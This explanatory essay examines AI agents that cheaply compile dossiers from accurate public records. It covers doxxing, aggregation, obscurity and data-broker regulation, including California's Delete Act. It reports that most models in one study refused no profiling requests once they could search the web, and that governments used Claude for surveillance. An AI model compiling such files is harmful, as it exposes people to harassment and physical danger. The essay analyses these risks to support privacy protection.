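# AI-Assisted Opposition Research and the Harmful Use of Accurate Public Records

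## What an opposition dossier is and how true facts can do harm

Opposition research means collecting facts about a person or group to use against them, usually in politics. Its product is a dossier, a file of facts about one person drawn from many sources, such as court cases, property deeds, campaign donations, old speeches, and social media posts. In the United States, both major parties pay firms to compile these files, and before they run, candidates often order one on themselves to learn what an opponent will find.

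Until recently, compiling an opposition dossier took people weeks. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work when it runs as an agent. An agent plans and carries out many steps, such as searching and reading web pages, toward a goal somebody has set. A private person with a grievance can therefore get a file that only a well-funded campaign could once afford. Fact-checking and defamation suits, the usual answers to a political smear, offer little help because everything in the file may be accurate.

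### Opposition research, OSINT and doxxing

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is a method of investigation that uses only sources anyone can consult or buy. Opposition research is one purpose for which people use that method. Doxxing is the act of publishing identifying or private information about a person without their consent, usually to expose, intimidate or discredit them.

A single piece of work can be opposition research, OSINT and doxxing at once. A campaign that reviews a rival's roll-call votes is using OSINT for opposition research, but it isn't doxxing anyone. If the campaign also traces an anonymous forum account to the rival and publishes the connection, its research becomes doxxing as well. A reporter who dates a bombing from satellite photographs is using OSINT without targeting an individual.

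In *Doxing* (2016), the philosopher David Douglas sorts cases of doxxing by what the victim loses. Deanonymizing doxxing takes away anonymity. In his example, the blog Gawker named the man behind "Violentacrez", a moderator of Reddit forums that carried voyeuristic photographs of women and pictures of underage girls, and the man lost his job. Targeting doxxing takes away obscurity by revealing details that let strangers physically find someone. The Nuremberg Files, a website that began in 1997, listed the names and personal details of American doctors who performed abortions, and of their families. Some of this information, such as clinic addresses, was probably already public, but Douglas counts the site as targeting partly because it presented the material in a way that promoted harassment. Delegitimizing doxxing attacks the victim's credibility. In the GamerGate campaign, a former boyfriend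 of the game developer Zoe Quinn posted an account of their failed relationship. She was then harassed for a long time, and others released her personal details as well.

As that last case suggests, the kinds overlap in practice. A name can be used to find an address, and Douglas observes that discrediting material gives people a motive to harass someone whose address they have. He thinks exposing someone's identity or conduct can be justified if it reveals wrongdoing that matters to the public and discloses no more than necessary, but he finds no such justification for targeting.

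Under this scheme, most of a campaign dossier is delegitimizing material, and some of it will pass Douglas's test. But the researcher also collects targeting material, intentionally or not, because deeds, voter registrations and court filings often include home addresses.

### How a campaign builds a dossier

The research starts with a timeline of the names the subject has used, the places they have lived and the jobs they have held. A campaign vetting its own candidate can ask the candidate for these details. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, lists questionnaires and interviews as parts of a full check, along with social media audits and searches of public records. A researcher investigating an opponent has to build the timeline from documents alone.

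Researchers check court records early because lawsuits, divorces, bankruptcies and tax liens produce sworn statements and financial figures. Many older files exist only on paper, so someone has to read them at the courthouse. Property records show what a person owns, what they paid for it, and whether they live where they say they do. Campaign finance filings list a candidate's donors and the candidate's own donations to other politicians. For a sitting legislator, "voting record" means the votes they cast and missed in office, while for a newcomer it means the official list of elections they voted in, which doesn't show whom they voted for.

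Governments release some records only when someone asks for them. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and the states have their own versions. Researchers use these laws to request emails, expense claims and personnel files, which can take months to arrive. Meanwhile, others go through everything the subject has said, including speeches, podcasts, local newspaper interviews and archived copies of deleted posts.

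The researcher then checks each claim against a document. A small example is from the 2026 Senate race in Maine, where Graham Platner, an oyster farmer and former Marine, ran for the Democratic nomination. *Graham Platner Says He 'Serves' as His Maine Town's Harbormaster* (Hasson and Goodman, 2026), published in the Washington Free Beacon, another conservative outlet, compared his statements with town records. Platner had said in February that he had been harbormaster for the last two years. The records showed that he had served about 18 months and left to start his campaign. The discrepancy is real, but it amounts to about half a year in a mostly clerical post.

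The last step is to release the material. Campaigns often hand it to a journalist, who confirms it independently and publishes it without naming them, and advertisements then quote the article. Campaigns can also publish the material directly. Briceno (2026) reported for Fox News that in May 2026 a group aligned with the Republican incumbent, Susan Collins, put up a website of Platner's "red flags", drawn from Reddit, other social media and press reports.

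### What the work costs when people do it

A thorough check of a Senate candidate costs roughly $20,000 and can take several weeks, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Rushed Vetting Preceded Graham Platner's Campaign* (2026). The resulting "book" can run to hundreds of pages. Platner's own team wanted something faster and paid a Democratic firm $6,250 for a short memo in three days. The memo flagged some of his Reddit posts but missed most of what later made news.

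oppofile's *The $6,250 Question*, a newsletter piece by a veteran of the trade, adds a comparison. In 1992 the writer's firm took on similar rushed jobs for about $2,500 a candidate, or some $6,000 in today's money. These are one man's recollection and one invoice, so they can't carry much weight, but they suggest that the arrival of the web did not by itself make a hurried human search cheaper. (The same piece describes a firm that drafts with Claude, has a person check every item, and charges $7,500 for a 20-page book.)

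Republican research on Graham Platner continued for months. Law Street Media's *Inside the Republican FOIA Oppo Research on Graham Platner* traced three requests to the State Department about the months he spent in Kabul in 2018 as a security contractor. An analyst at the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, filed the first on August 25, 2025, six days after Platner entered the race. The department closed it in under two weeks. A second analyst filed a similar request in January 2026, asking for personnel files and records of travel, housing, complaints and pay. Both analysts largely treated Platner as a federal employee, which he had not been, and Law Street Media judges their requests too broad to succeed. In March an outside firm, Fulcrum Intel, filed a much more specific request that named the contract he had worked under and asked for duty rosters,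 incident reports and use-of-force reports.

Three professionals spent seven months learning how to make one request to one agency, and Law Street Media does not mention any records being released. Platner's campaign collapsed in July 2026 for other reasons: his posts, a tattoo that resembled a Nazi symbol, and allegations of abuse. In June, he had told Maine Public that a former partner's allegations were "just not true" (Michigan Public, 2026).

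Federal filings show that political committees paid Argus Insight, a research firm that works for Republicans, $918,600 between January 2025 and May 2026, or about $54,000 a month. The Republican National Committee paid $718,600 of it. That money covers all of the firm's political work. Argus filed none of the three requests, but the first analyst took a job there a month after filing. The total therefore reflects the cost of keeping professional researchers available and is a poor guide to the price of a single file. Fulcrum's receipts are a better guide. The Senate committee made a $30,000 payment to Fulcrum dated one day before the State Department received the March request, though nothing in the filings ties the payment to that request.

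Political parties will pay the high price of a dossier on someone who might win a Senate seat, but hardly anyone would pay that much for one on a county health officer.

### How harmless facts combine

A hypothetical health officer closed a school during a measles outbreak and angered some of the parents. Four facts about her are public.

1. The county's staff page has a short biography, which mentions that she sings.
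2. A community choir's concert programme lists her among the altos.
3. The choir's website invites new members to rehearsals, on Tuesdays from seven to nine in a church hall.
4. The minutes of the county health board record that it moved its meetings from Tuesday to Wednesday because the health officer has a standing commitment.

Each item had a good reason to be public, and none would seem worrying on its own. Together, they place her in a particular building every Tuesday evening. The biography makes it likely that the alto and the official are the same woman, a step investigators call identity resolution. The choir's website gives the time and place, and the minutes show that she attends each week. No source published the conclusion, which emerged only when someone combined the four pages. Douglas, borrowing from the sociologist Gary Marx, calls this "pattern knowledge", which lets others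 recognize a person by regular habits, such as catching the same bus each morning.

Aggregation is combining separate facts so that together they reveal more than each does alone. In *The Digital Person*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2004) calls the result the "aggregation effect" and compares it to a Seurat painting, in which dots that mean nothing individually form a picture. He adds that a dull detail may matter only because it gives access to a richer record, as a Social Security number does. When Solove (2002) wrote *Access and Aggregation*, American law tended to assume that a fact in a public record could no longer be private. He proposed treating privacy instead as an expectation about how accessible a fact is, which allows a fact to be public and still hard to reach.

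The U.S. Supreme Court case *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) began when a CBS correspondent and a press freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal histories, or "rap sheets", of four members of the Medico family. A state commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the files after their subjects died but withheld the fourth, on Charles Medico. The requesters argued that they wanted only matters of public record, and that a list of arrests and convictions could not be private because those events happen in public.

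The Court held that people keep a substantial privacy interest in their rap sheets even when the separate records are public. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The protection a public fact has because it takes effort to find is known as practical obscurity, the government's term in the case. All nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold the file. Seven of them also adopted a general rule that releasing a rap sheet is an unwarranted invasion of privacy under FOIA when the subject is a private citizen and the file contains no information about the government's own conduct. The requester's motive made no difference, since a file open to CBS would also be open to any neighbor or employer. Justice Harry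 Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the rule too blunt. He wrote that the FBI might properly disclose a congressional candidate's conviction for tax fraud.

The ruling concerned what a federal agency must disclose. Anyone could still visit every courthouse and compile the same list. The Court had little reason to worry about that in 1989, when the travel required was the obstacle. Data brokers, which sell personal information about people who are not their customers, have since made many such trips unnecessary.

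Practical obscurity depends on how much effort it takes to find a record, so it shrinks as that effort does. In 2004, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offered an account of privacy that does not depend on effort, which she called contextual integrity. People share information in settings that have norms about who may pass what to whom, and on what terms. For example, a doctor may pass on what a patient says about an illness to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. A transfer that breaks these norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret and was easy to pass on.

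A dossier on the health officer clearly fails the test. The choir printed her name for an audience and its rehearsal times for people who might like to sing, and the dossier gives both to someone who wants to confront her. The test works less well on candidates, because people disagree about the norms of an election. A campaign researcher will say that voters are entitled to know about a candidate's lawsuits and old speeches, and that an election calls for moving those records from the courthouse to the newspaper. Nissenbaum's account allows this if the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. It is harder to see how sharing a candidate's choir schedule would serve the purposes of an election.

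### How a true file does harm

A fabricated smear, such as a forged letter or a faked recording, falls under "distortion" in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary of Solove's later work. Defamation law covers this category. The target of a fabricated smear can respond by proving it false, but the target of an accurate file has nothing to disprove.

The most obvious harm is physical danger. Someone who knows where the health officer will be on Tuesday can wait for her outside. The file's accuracy makes this possible, because a mistake about the day would have protected her. A home address enables other harms, such as swatting, a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to the door.

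A dossier can also damage someone's reputation through selection. A compiler may read ten thousand posts and print nine that are all genuine but together can give a wrong idea of the person who wrote them. Solove gives the example of an arrest at a civil rights era protest, which a database records as "disorderly conduct", making it look the same as a vandal's arrest. Douglas cites an example from the researcher danah boyd. A college applicant wrote that he wanted to leave his gang-ridden neighborhood, and an admissions officer who had found gang insignia on his MySpace page asked why he would lie. Boyd answered that a boy living there might need the insignia to survive. Still, every news story involves selection, and no voter will read ten thousand posts. Selection wrongs someone when the omitted material would have changed a fair reader's mind, but that standard is hard to write into a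 rule.

A dossier can intimidate its target even if nobody else reads it. Suppose the health officer finds a sheet of paper in her mailbox with the name of the church hall and the words "Tuesdays, seven to nine". The note contains no threat or demand, so it is not blackmail by Douglas's definitions, and it is not yet doxxing because nobody has published anything. She may still give up the choir or her job. Douglas describes a real case nearly as slight, in which someone received a pizza they had not ordered, under the name of an accused murderer they knew.

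## The view that cost protected people and AI removes it

On one view, the health officer was safe for years because few people dislike a county official enough to go to the trouble of finding and combining the four online pages about her. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) open *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* with the claim that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation." The four computer scientists built an agent that matched professional investigators at about an eighteenth of the cost, and they argue that such agents are eroding this protection.

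Nothing about the health officer has to become more public for this to be true. Only the price of combining the pages has changed.

### Obscurity as a form of privacy

Legal scholars had been working on the same idea since the Supreme Court's rap-sheet ruling of 1989. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, complained that courts generally treated information as public if any hypothetical stranger could reach it on the internet. Internet users don't behave as if that were so. They adopt pseudonyms, keep several profiles and stay out of search results, and they may rely on these habits more than on anything else to protect their privacy. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Frederic Stutzman, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, proposed that information is obscure online when it lacks at least one of the factors a stranger needs to find or understand it. They named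 four, which the health officer's case can illustrate:

- **Search visibility:** whether a search engine will turn the information up. The choir's concert programme may be a file that no search engine has indexed.
- **Unprotected access:** whether a reader can open it without a password or permission. All four of the pages about her are open.
- **Identification:** whether it shows whom it concerns. The programme names an alto but doesn't mention that she works for the county.
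- **Clarity:** whether an outsider can make sense of it. The "standing commitment" in the minutes means little to someone who has never heard of the choir.

Obscurity in this sense comes in degrees, and it differs from anonymity. A barista may recognize a customer every morning and know nothing else about her. People can also lose obscurity without anyone disclosing anything. Hartzog and Stutzman imagine a website that adds facial recognition to its search tool, years after people uploaded photographs that nobody could search by face. They found that American law had no consistent answer to questions such as whether the site had broken a promise to those people.

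One reason is the word "public". In 2016 a group of Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their answers to questions about drugs and sex, without trying to anonymize it. When critics objected, one of the researchers replied, "Data is already public." Hartzog (2019), in *The Public Information Fallacy*, argues that this reply doesn't settle the matter, because the law has no fixed definition of "public". The word can describe information that anyone could reach, that many people know, that matters to society, that isn't private, or that a government has designated as public. The Super Bowl halftime show is public on most of these definitions, while the choir's rehearsal time is public only in the sense that anyone could look it up. Hartzog therefore considers calling something public a value judgment, and argues that people who use the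 label to justify surveillance should have to defend that judgment.

Hartzog and Daniel Solove later applied the point to scraping, the automated extraction of large amounts of data from the web. Their article *The Great Scrape* calls for a reckoning between scraping and privacy law. Solove writes on his website TeachPrivacy that scrapers act "as if all publicly available data were free for the taking", although privacy law regularly protects data that other people can see.

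### The cost threshold

None of these scholars thought obscurity could stop everyone. Hartzog and Selinger (2013) wrote in *Obscurity* that "competent and determined data hunters" can always get through, while the effort deters less committed people. In a simple model of this idea, an actor investigates a person when the file is worth more to that actor than it costs.

In an example with invented numbers, a political group ranks everyone it might want a file on, and the file on the *r*-th person is worth 10,000/*r* dollars to it. The first file is worth $10,000, the second $5,000 and the hundredth $100. If each file costs *c* dollars, the group investigates everyone whose rank *r* is less than 10,000/*c*. That is 33 people at $300 a file and 666 at $15. If the health officer ranks 400th, her file is worth $25, so the group would investigate her at $15 a file but not at $300.

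The group spends almost the same amount, $9,900 for 33 files at the old price and $9,990 for 666 at the new one, so it can investigate twenty times as many people without a bigger budget or a new motive. The price may fall further. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a separate study of profiling by language models, put the cost of a comprehensive profile at less than $3 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At $3 each, the group would investigate 3,333 people.

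These results depend heavily on how quickly value falls from one target to the next. In the table, the two prices stay the same and only that assumption changes.

| Value of the files (invented) | People worth investigating at $300 | People worth investigating at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steeply: 10,000/*r*² | 5 | 25 |
| Falls as above: 10,000/*r* | 33 | 666 |
| Falls slowly: 10,000/√*r* | 1,111 | 444,444 |
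| Ten famous people at $50,000 each, everyone else at $5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 people at $20 each | 0 | 100,000 |

Research on Senate candidates probably looks most like the row with ten famous people. The parties already pay for files on these candidates, so a lower price will mostly buy them thicker ones. Fraud looks more like the last row, since a criminal can make a little money from almost anybody. *AI-powered OSINT* (2026), published on the security company ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, makes that argument, warning that cheaper research makes everyone a viable target.

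Personal grudges fit none of the rows well, because the people who hold them don't share a single list of targets. An angry parent at the health officer's school has only her as a target. He might spend $15 and an evening researching her, but not $300. If there are many people like him, each with a different target and little money, the fall in price matters more to them than to any political party. This seems to be the best reason to expect that ordinary people will be affected, though it rests on a guess about how many people like him there are.

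The model also leaves out the cost of using a file. Somebody has to read it, then write the letter or wait outside the church hall. If that takes $200 worth of time per target, the full cost falls from $500 to $215, and the number of people worth pursuing rises from about 20 to 46, rather than from 33 to 666. Cheap dossiers should therefore matter most where using them is also cheap, as with a fraudulent email or an anonymous post.

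### Accomplices, skill and suspicion

An investigation used to require other people's cooperation as well as money. Anyone who hired an investigator had to name the target, and the investigator could ask why, turn down the job or testify about it later. A government that wanted files on thousands of its critics needed a large staff willing to compile them. Developers can train a model to refuse such work, but *Profiling for Pennies* found that most of the models it tested refused no requests once they could search the web.

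Skill was another barrier. Lermen's *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* describes an earlier study of deanonymization, or finding the real person behind an anonymous account. Researchers had known for years that a handful of attributes can single a person out, but the clues were usually scattered through ordinary prose that a human investigator had to read and reason about. Language models can do both, so the angry parent no longer needs an investigator's skill.

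Finally, a lower price removes the need for a reason to pick one target over another. When a file costs $300, a sensible investigator wants some grounds for suspicion before starting. When it costs $15, the investigator can search without any. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants leverage over a city government with 1,000 employees. Ten of them have secrets worth $2,000 each to the service, but it doesn't know which ten. Investigating everyone would uncover $20,000 worth of secrets, at a cost of $300,000 at the old price or $15,000 at the new one. At the new price, the service would therefore investigate all 1,000 people, even though none of them did anything to attract its attention and 990 have nothing it can use.

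Some evidence suggests that governments are moving this way, but it is thin. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to map relationships and identify targets. The campaign group can't be certain because the agencies do this work almost entirely in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) reports that US government agencies increasingly use AI tools to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists. A government can list such people by their membership of a group, without suspecting any of them individually.

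### Limits on compiling a file

Paleka and colleagues warn that "without legal limits" AI will give governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. People who share their view want those limits to cover profiling as well as disclosure. A ban on disclosure takes effect when someone publishes a file, so it would miss whoever left the note in the health officer's mailbox. A limit on profiling would apply earlier, when someone compiles the file or tells an agent to do it. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 takes this position in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), its article about the study, arguing that the law should cover the mass automated collection and analysis of public information. It also reports that the researchers want AI companies to test models for this misuse before release, as the companies already do for hacking.

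Other proposals would restore some of the effort that finding information once took. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, recommend making government surveillance harder through measures such as warrants and strong encryption. Hartzog and Stutzman suggest that a court could order a website to make a page harder to find instead of removing it. They also propose a "duty to maintain obscurity", under which people who receive information could share it only if they kept it about as hard to find as before. Lermen wants platforms to detect scrapers, restrict bulk exports and limit how fast software can collect user data. Hartzog and Selinger (2026), in *On the Right to Obscurity*, argue that American law protects seclusion and secrecy but largely neglects the kind of privacy people use most.

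All of these measures let some information through. California, for example, gave minors a right to delete what they had posted online, but critics pointed out that the law did not cover copies that other people had reposted. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society accepted the criticism but defended the law because it still made embarrassing posts harder to find.

The threshold model supports that defence, since a measure that raises the cost of a file protects some people even if it stops nobody outright. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $30,000 penalty adds $300 to the expected cost of each file. This raises the expected cost of a $15 file to $315, and the political group goes back to investigating 31 people. But the penalty deters only those who think they might be caught, and someone abroad running a downloaded model may not think so. It would also deter a local reporter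 investigating a mayor, unless the law exempted journalism and defined who qualifies.

### The search-engine objection

People have announced the end of privacy many times. In 1999, Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun Microsystems, said, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." *Privacy Fallacies and Fatalism* traces this belief from early photography through databases, the internet and big data to AI.

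Search engines are the most difficult precedent for the cost view. They made it almost free to look up a stranger, and they raised much the same fears as AI does now. When Facebook announced Graph Search in January 2013, Hartzog and Selinger accepted that it appeared to respect privacy settings, but warned that it would weaken people's obscurity by making what they had posted easier to find. Yet most people have never been the subject of a dossier. A critic can reasonably conclude that cost was never the main protection, and that ordinary people were safe because nobody was interested in them.

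One reply is that the earlier alarm was partly justified. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice had been public all along, and Paleka and colleagues cite the case as a sign that courts see a privacy interest in information being hard to find.

The stronger part is that search engines removed only some of the work. They mainly changed search visibility, one of Hartzog and Stutzman's four factors. A search for the health officer's name returns a list of pages, but a person still has to read them, decide which are about her and connect the details. Those hours make up most of an investigator's bill, which would explain why the web did not seem to make rushed candidate checks cheaper. Agents also do the reading and matching, so they weaken the protection that came from missing identification and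 poor clarity.

The cost argument is a good answer to the claim that agents are just another search engine, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody is interested in compiling files on most people. The experiments on AI profiling measure what a file costs. The subjects in the December 2026 study were volunteers, so it could not show how many people would order a file on a neighbor or a county official. If hardly anyone has an enemy who would spend even $15 on a file, most people will still be left alone even if the price keeps falling.

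## The view that data brokers, not language models, are the main problem

The angry parent could have found the health officer's address without an AI agent by typing her name into a people-search site, a data broker's website that sells addresses, relatives' names and similar details to anyone. Such sites were in business long before language models, and the suspect in the June 2025 shootings of Minnesota legislators had a written list of them. On this view, it is a mistake to blame language models, as the cost argument does. The facts most likely to get someone hurt were already cheap and searchable by name, so lawmakers should target the companies that sell them.

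### What a people-search site sells

Data brokers gather records in bulk. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists brokers' sources as public records, web crawls, online activity, details that people supply themselves, and other brokers.

A people-search site then has to work out which records describe the same person. Suppose a deed gives a name and an address, a marketing list gives the same name and address with a phone number, and a third file has only that phone number and an email address. The deed and the third file have nothing in common, but each shares a detail with the marketing list, so software can join all three without anyone reading them. The method goes wrong when two people have the same name, or when a phone company gives an old number to a new customer.

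*Data Defense*, a 2024 report by the American consumer group Consumer Reports, says a finished profile may include home and email addresses, phone numbers, past jobs, relatives, marriages and divorces, lawsuits, bankruptcies and arrests, along with wrong and outdated entries. Visitors can often see part of a profile free, and sometimes pay "a modest fee" or subscribe to see the rest. In effect, the site sells a rough version of the timeline a campaign researcher starts with.

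Market researchers estimate that there are about 5,000 data brokers. In 2024, He and colleagues counted 764 on the public registers of California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont, the four American states that require brokers to register.

Governments buy from this market too. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, explains that federal agencies read this ruling as covering only data they compel a company to produce, so they buy similar data without a warrant. One case from 2020 involved US Special Operations Command, which had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

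### Investigation tools before language models

Investigators had software for following leads well before they had chatbots. Username search checks whether a handle exists on many websites, which is useful because people reuse their handles. Face search converts a face into a set of numbers and looks for photographs collected from the web that have similar numbers. Someone still has to check the leads from both, since strangers can choose the same handle and people can look alike.

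Link mapping draws people, companies, phone numbers and addresses as points and joins any two that share a record. Police and intelligence agencies have used it on a large scale. Just Security cites FALCON-SA, a tool from the software company Palantir, which US immigration authorities used to connect records across government and commercial databases. With these tools, analysts could already work out a person's daily routine and circle of contacts, which they call a "pattern of life".

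So even without a language model, an agency with a budget could do to its targets roughly what the four web pages do to the health officer. But the tools generally needed a shared identifier, such as a name or a phone number, and someone had to sort the information into categories first.

### Motive, checking and publicity

Anyone who blames the brokers has to explain why such an open market hasn't led to more attacks. The usual answer is that price never held people back. Hardly anyone wants to hurt a county official, and someone who does must still make sure they have the right person. Many facts also do little damage until they reach an audience. Graham Platner's Reddit posts did him no harm until he ran for the Senate and reporters wrote about them.

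Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, which makes Claude, has given this argument some support. Anthropic had caught people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using Claude for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* paraphrases Klein as saying that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

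The remark is weaker evidence than it seems. Klein was talking about states, which already had the motive and the staff, not angry parents. Anthropic also found that a religious affairs intelligence operation in China had gone from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Without knowing how much the old teams produced, it is hard to tell whether the government now has files on more people. But it could, even if Klein is right. In the threshold model, motive determines the order of the list of targets and price determines how far down the list the office goes, so a government can keep the same kinds of target and still investigate many more people.

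Language models may also change who gets investigated. Just Security points out that an analyst can now start with a characteristic, such as being likely to attend a protest, and ask a model to find everyone in a dataset who seems to share it. This lets a government open files on people it had never heard of.

Checking and publicity are weaker limits than they first appear. Newspapers and campaigns check their facts because they face consequences for mistakes. An anonymous harasser faces none for sending a mob to the wrong house, and officials may also skip the checking because people tend to trust computer output. Publicity matters a great deal for a smear, but the person who left the note in the health officer's mailbox didn't need it.

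This argument is also in some tension with the remedy that usually goes with it. If motive were the only real limit, closing every broker would make little difference. The more defensible version is that few people have a motive, but those few can do serious harm, and brokers save them most of the work. Like the argument about AI, this version is about how much effort the harm takes. The two differ mainly on which part of the work should be made harder first.

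### Opting out, or paying someone to do it

The oldest way to reduce the personal data available from brokers is to ask each site to remove a profile. Every site has its own procedure. Some require a driver's license number, and others send a confirmation to an email address the person lost access to years ago. Reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages carried code to keep the pages out of Google's results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*). Removal services submit the requests for a fee, which in 2024 ranged from $19.99 to more than $1,000 a year.

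Consumer Reports tested seven of these services in 2023 with 32 volunteers from New York and California. The testers searched 13 popular people-search sites, signed up 28 volunteers for a service, and filled in the opt-out forms by hand for the other four. They checked the sites again after a week, a month and four months.

| Method | Price per year (July 2024) | Profiles gone after four months |
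|---|---|---|
| Opting out by hand | $0 | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 4% |

The services removed 117 of 332 profiles, or 35%. Price did not reliably predict results. The test included only four people per service, and the testers gave the services little information, so a customer who provides more might get better results.

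The results show no sign that a legal right to opt out helped people remove their profiles, which should worry anyone who hopes the law will fix this. California already required brokers to respond to opt-out requests, while New York had no general privacy law. Yet counting the manual requests, 36% of the Californians' profiles disappeared, compared with 43% of the New Yorkers'. The gap may well be due to chance.

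He and colleagues ran a later test with 71 people, mostly students, and four services. After 30 days, the services had removed an average of 48.2% of the records they found for each person, ranging from 23.4% for Kanary to 76.6% for Incogni. This may not be a real improvement on the 35% in the Consumer Reports test, because Consumer Reports checked the people-search sites directly, while He and colleagues relied on each service's own status labels. One service used the same label for records it had removed and records it had never found.

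The second test also checked whether the records that the services found were about the right people, which the first had not done. When 25 participants reviewed the records, they recognized only 41.1% as being about themselves. Another 30.7% were about someone else, and the participants couldn't tell whether the rest were about them. A service can therefore report many successful removals while deleting strangers' records and leaving its customer's address in place.

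Even a high removal rate protects people less than it suggests, because an enemy needs only one site that still lists them. Consumer Reports' volunteers started with profiles on about 12 of the 13 sites, and every customer of a removal service still appeared on at least one after four months. If a much better service had a 95% chance of success at each of 12 sites, independently of the others, its chance of removing all 12 profiles would be 0.95^12, or about 54%, and nearly half of its customers would still be listed somewhere.

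### The federal rule that regulators withdrew

A different approach is to limit who can buy the data. The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers* describes a rule that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in December 2024. It would have treated data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes credit bureaus. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts when these agencies may supply a report and who may obtain one.

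The rule would have made the brokers it covered ask why a client wants a file, as private investigators did. A website that takes a card payment has no reason to ask, but a consumer reporting agency can release a report only for legally permitted reasons, which don't include a grudge over a school closure.

The bureau withdrew the proposed rule in May 2025, after a change of administration. The bureau's acting director wrote in the withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), that the proposal no longer matched the bureau's reading of the law or its policy aims, and that commenters had questioned its authority to issue many of the provisions. The industry's trade association, CDIA (2025), had made the same objection and welcomed the decision. Consumer Reports, which had supported the rule, said the withdrawal would leave people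 exposed to scams and identity theft.

The objection about authority is serious. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 with lenders, insurers and employers in mind, and a court might have refused to extend it to all data brokers. Congress could settle this with a new law, but it has moved slowly even on the narrower question of what data the government may buy. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop federal agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up. A similar bill was still pending in mid-2026, according to Just Security.

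### California's Delete Act

California has gone furthest in regulating data brokers. Four states regulate them, but only California lets people send a single deletion request to all those registered there, according to Jaworski's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* California's Delete Act defines a broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. The act also required the California Privacy Protection Agency, or CalPrivacy, to build the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public on January 1, 2026. New Jersey's Daniel's Law gives judges, prosecutors and police officers a separate right over their home addresses.

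CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains the process. A resident proves that they live in California and then enters details such as a name, email address and phone number. DROP hashes each detail, turning it into a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. A broker downloads the codes, hashes its own records the same way and compares the two lists. It learns whom a request concerns only if it already holds that person's details.

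This matching is strict. An old email address produces a different code from a new one, so a broker that has only the old address won't find a resident who entered only the new one. Residents can add identifiers for their phones and cars to improve the chance of a match.

Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and, within another 45 days, report what they did, so a person may wait about 90 days for a result. If a broker can't verify a request, it must at least stop selling the person's data. The penalties are $200 a day for failing to register and $200 per request per day for failing to delete, according to Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable*. A broker that ignored 1,000 deletion requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Only the agency can bring a case under the Act. It has already fined a Virginia broker $36,400 for registering late,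 as Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports.

Brokers started slowly, with about 30% of those registered processing requests in the first week, when roughly 450,000 requests were waiting. By early October more than 550,000 people had signed up. CalPrivacy reported that 99% of them had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. In late November it counted over 600,000 users, with an average of more than 200 deletions each.

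These are large numbers for a system that had been compulsory for less than four months. No removal service in either test came close to that scale, and the state charges residents nothing. Still, 600,000 people are only about 1.5% of California's population, and the brokers supply the deletion figures themselves. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, found that under the regulations a broker can accurately report a record as deleted while keeping exempt data, data it collected directly from the person, and backup copies. A deletion also counts the same whether the broker held a single phone number or a full profile. Independent audits, which could test the brokers' claims, don't begin until 2028.

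The most important exemption here is for public records, which CalPrivacy gives as a common example of information a broker may keep. If the health officer lives in California and signs up, a people-search site must delete an address it bought from a marketing company, but it can keep the same address if it came from her property deed. The law therefore works better on data that advertisers value, such as shopping habits and device identifiers, than on the home addresses and court cases that go into a dossier. It also reaches only brokers that register, and 71.7% of the brokers that He and colleagues found on removal services' lists had not registered in any of the four states.

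A California law signed in September 2026 extends the right to have ordinary businesses delete personal data. From January 2027, the right will cover data they obtained from third parties as well as data they collected from the customer. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) says businesses routinely add such third-party data to their customer records. The change will reduce the number of copies in circulation, but it doesn't apply to the public records many of them come from.

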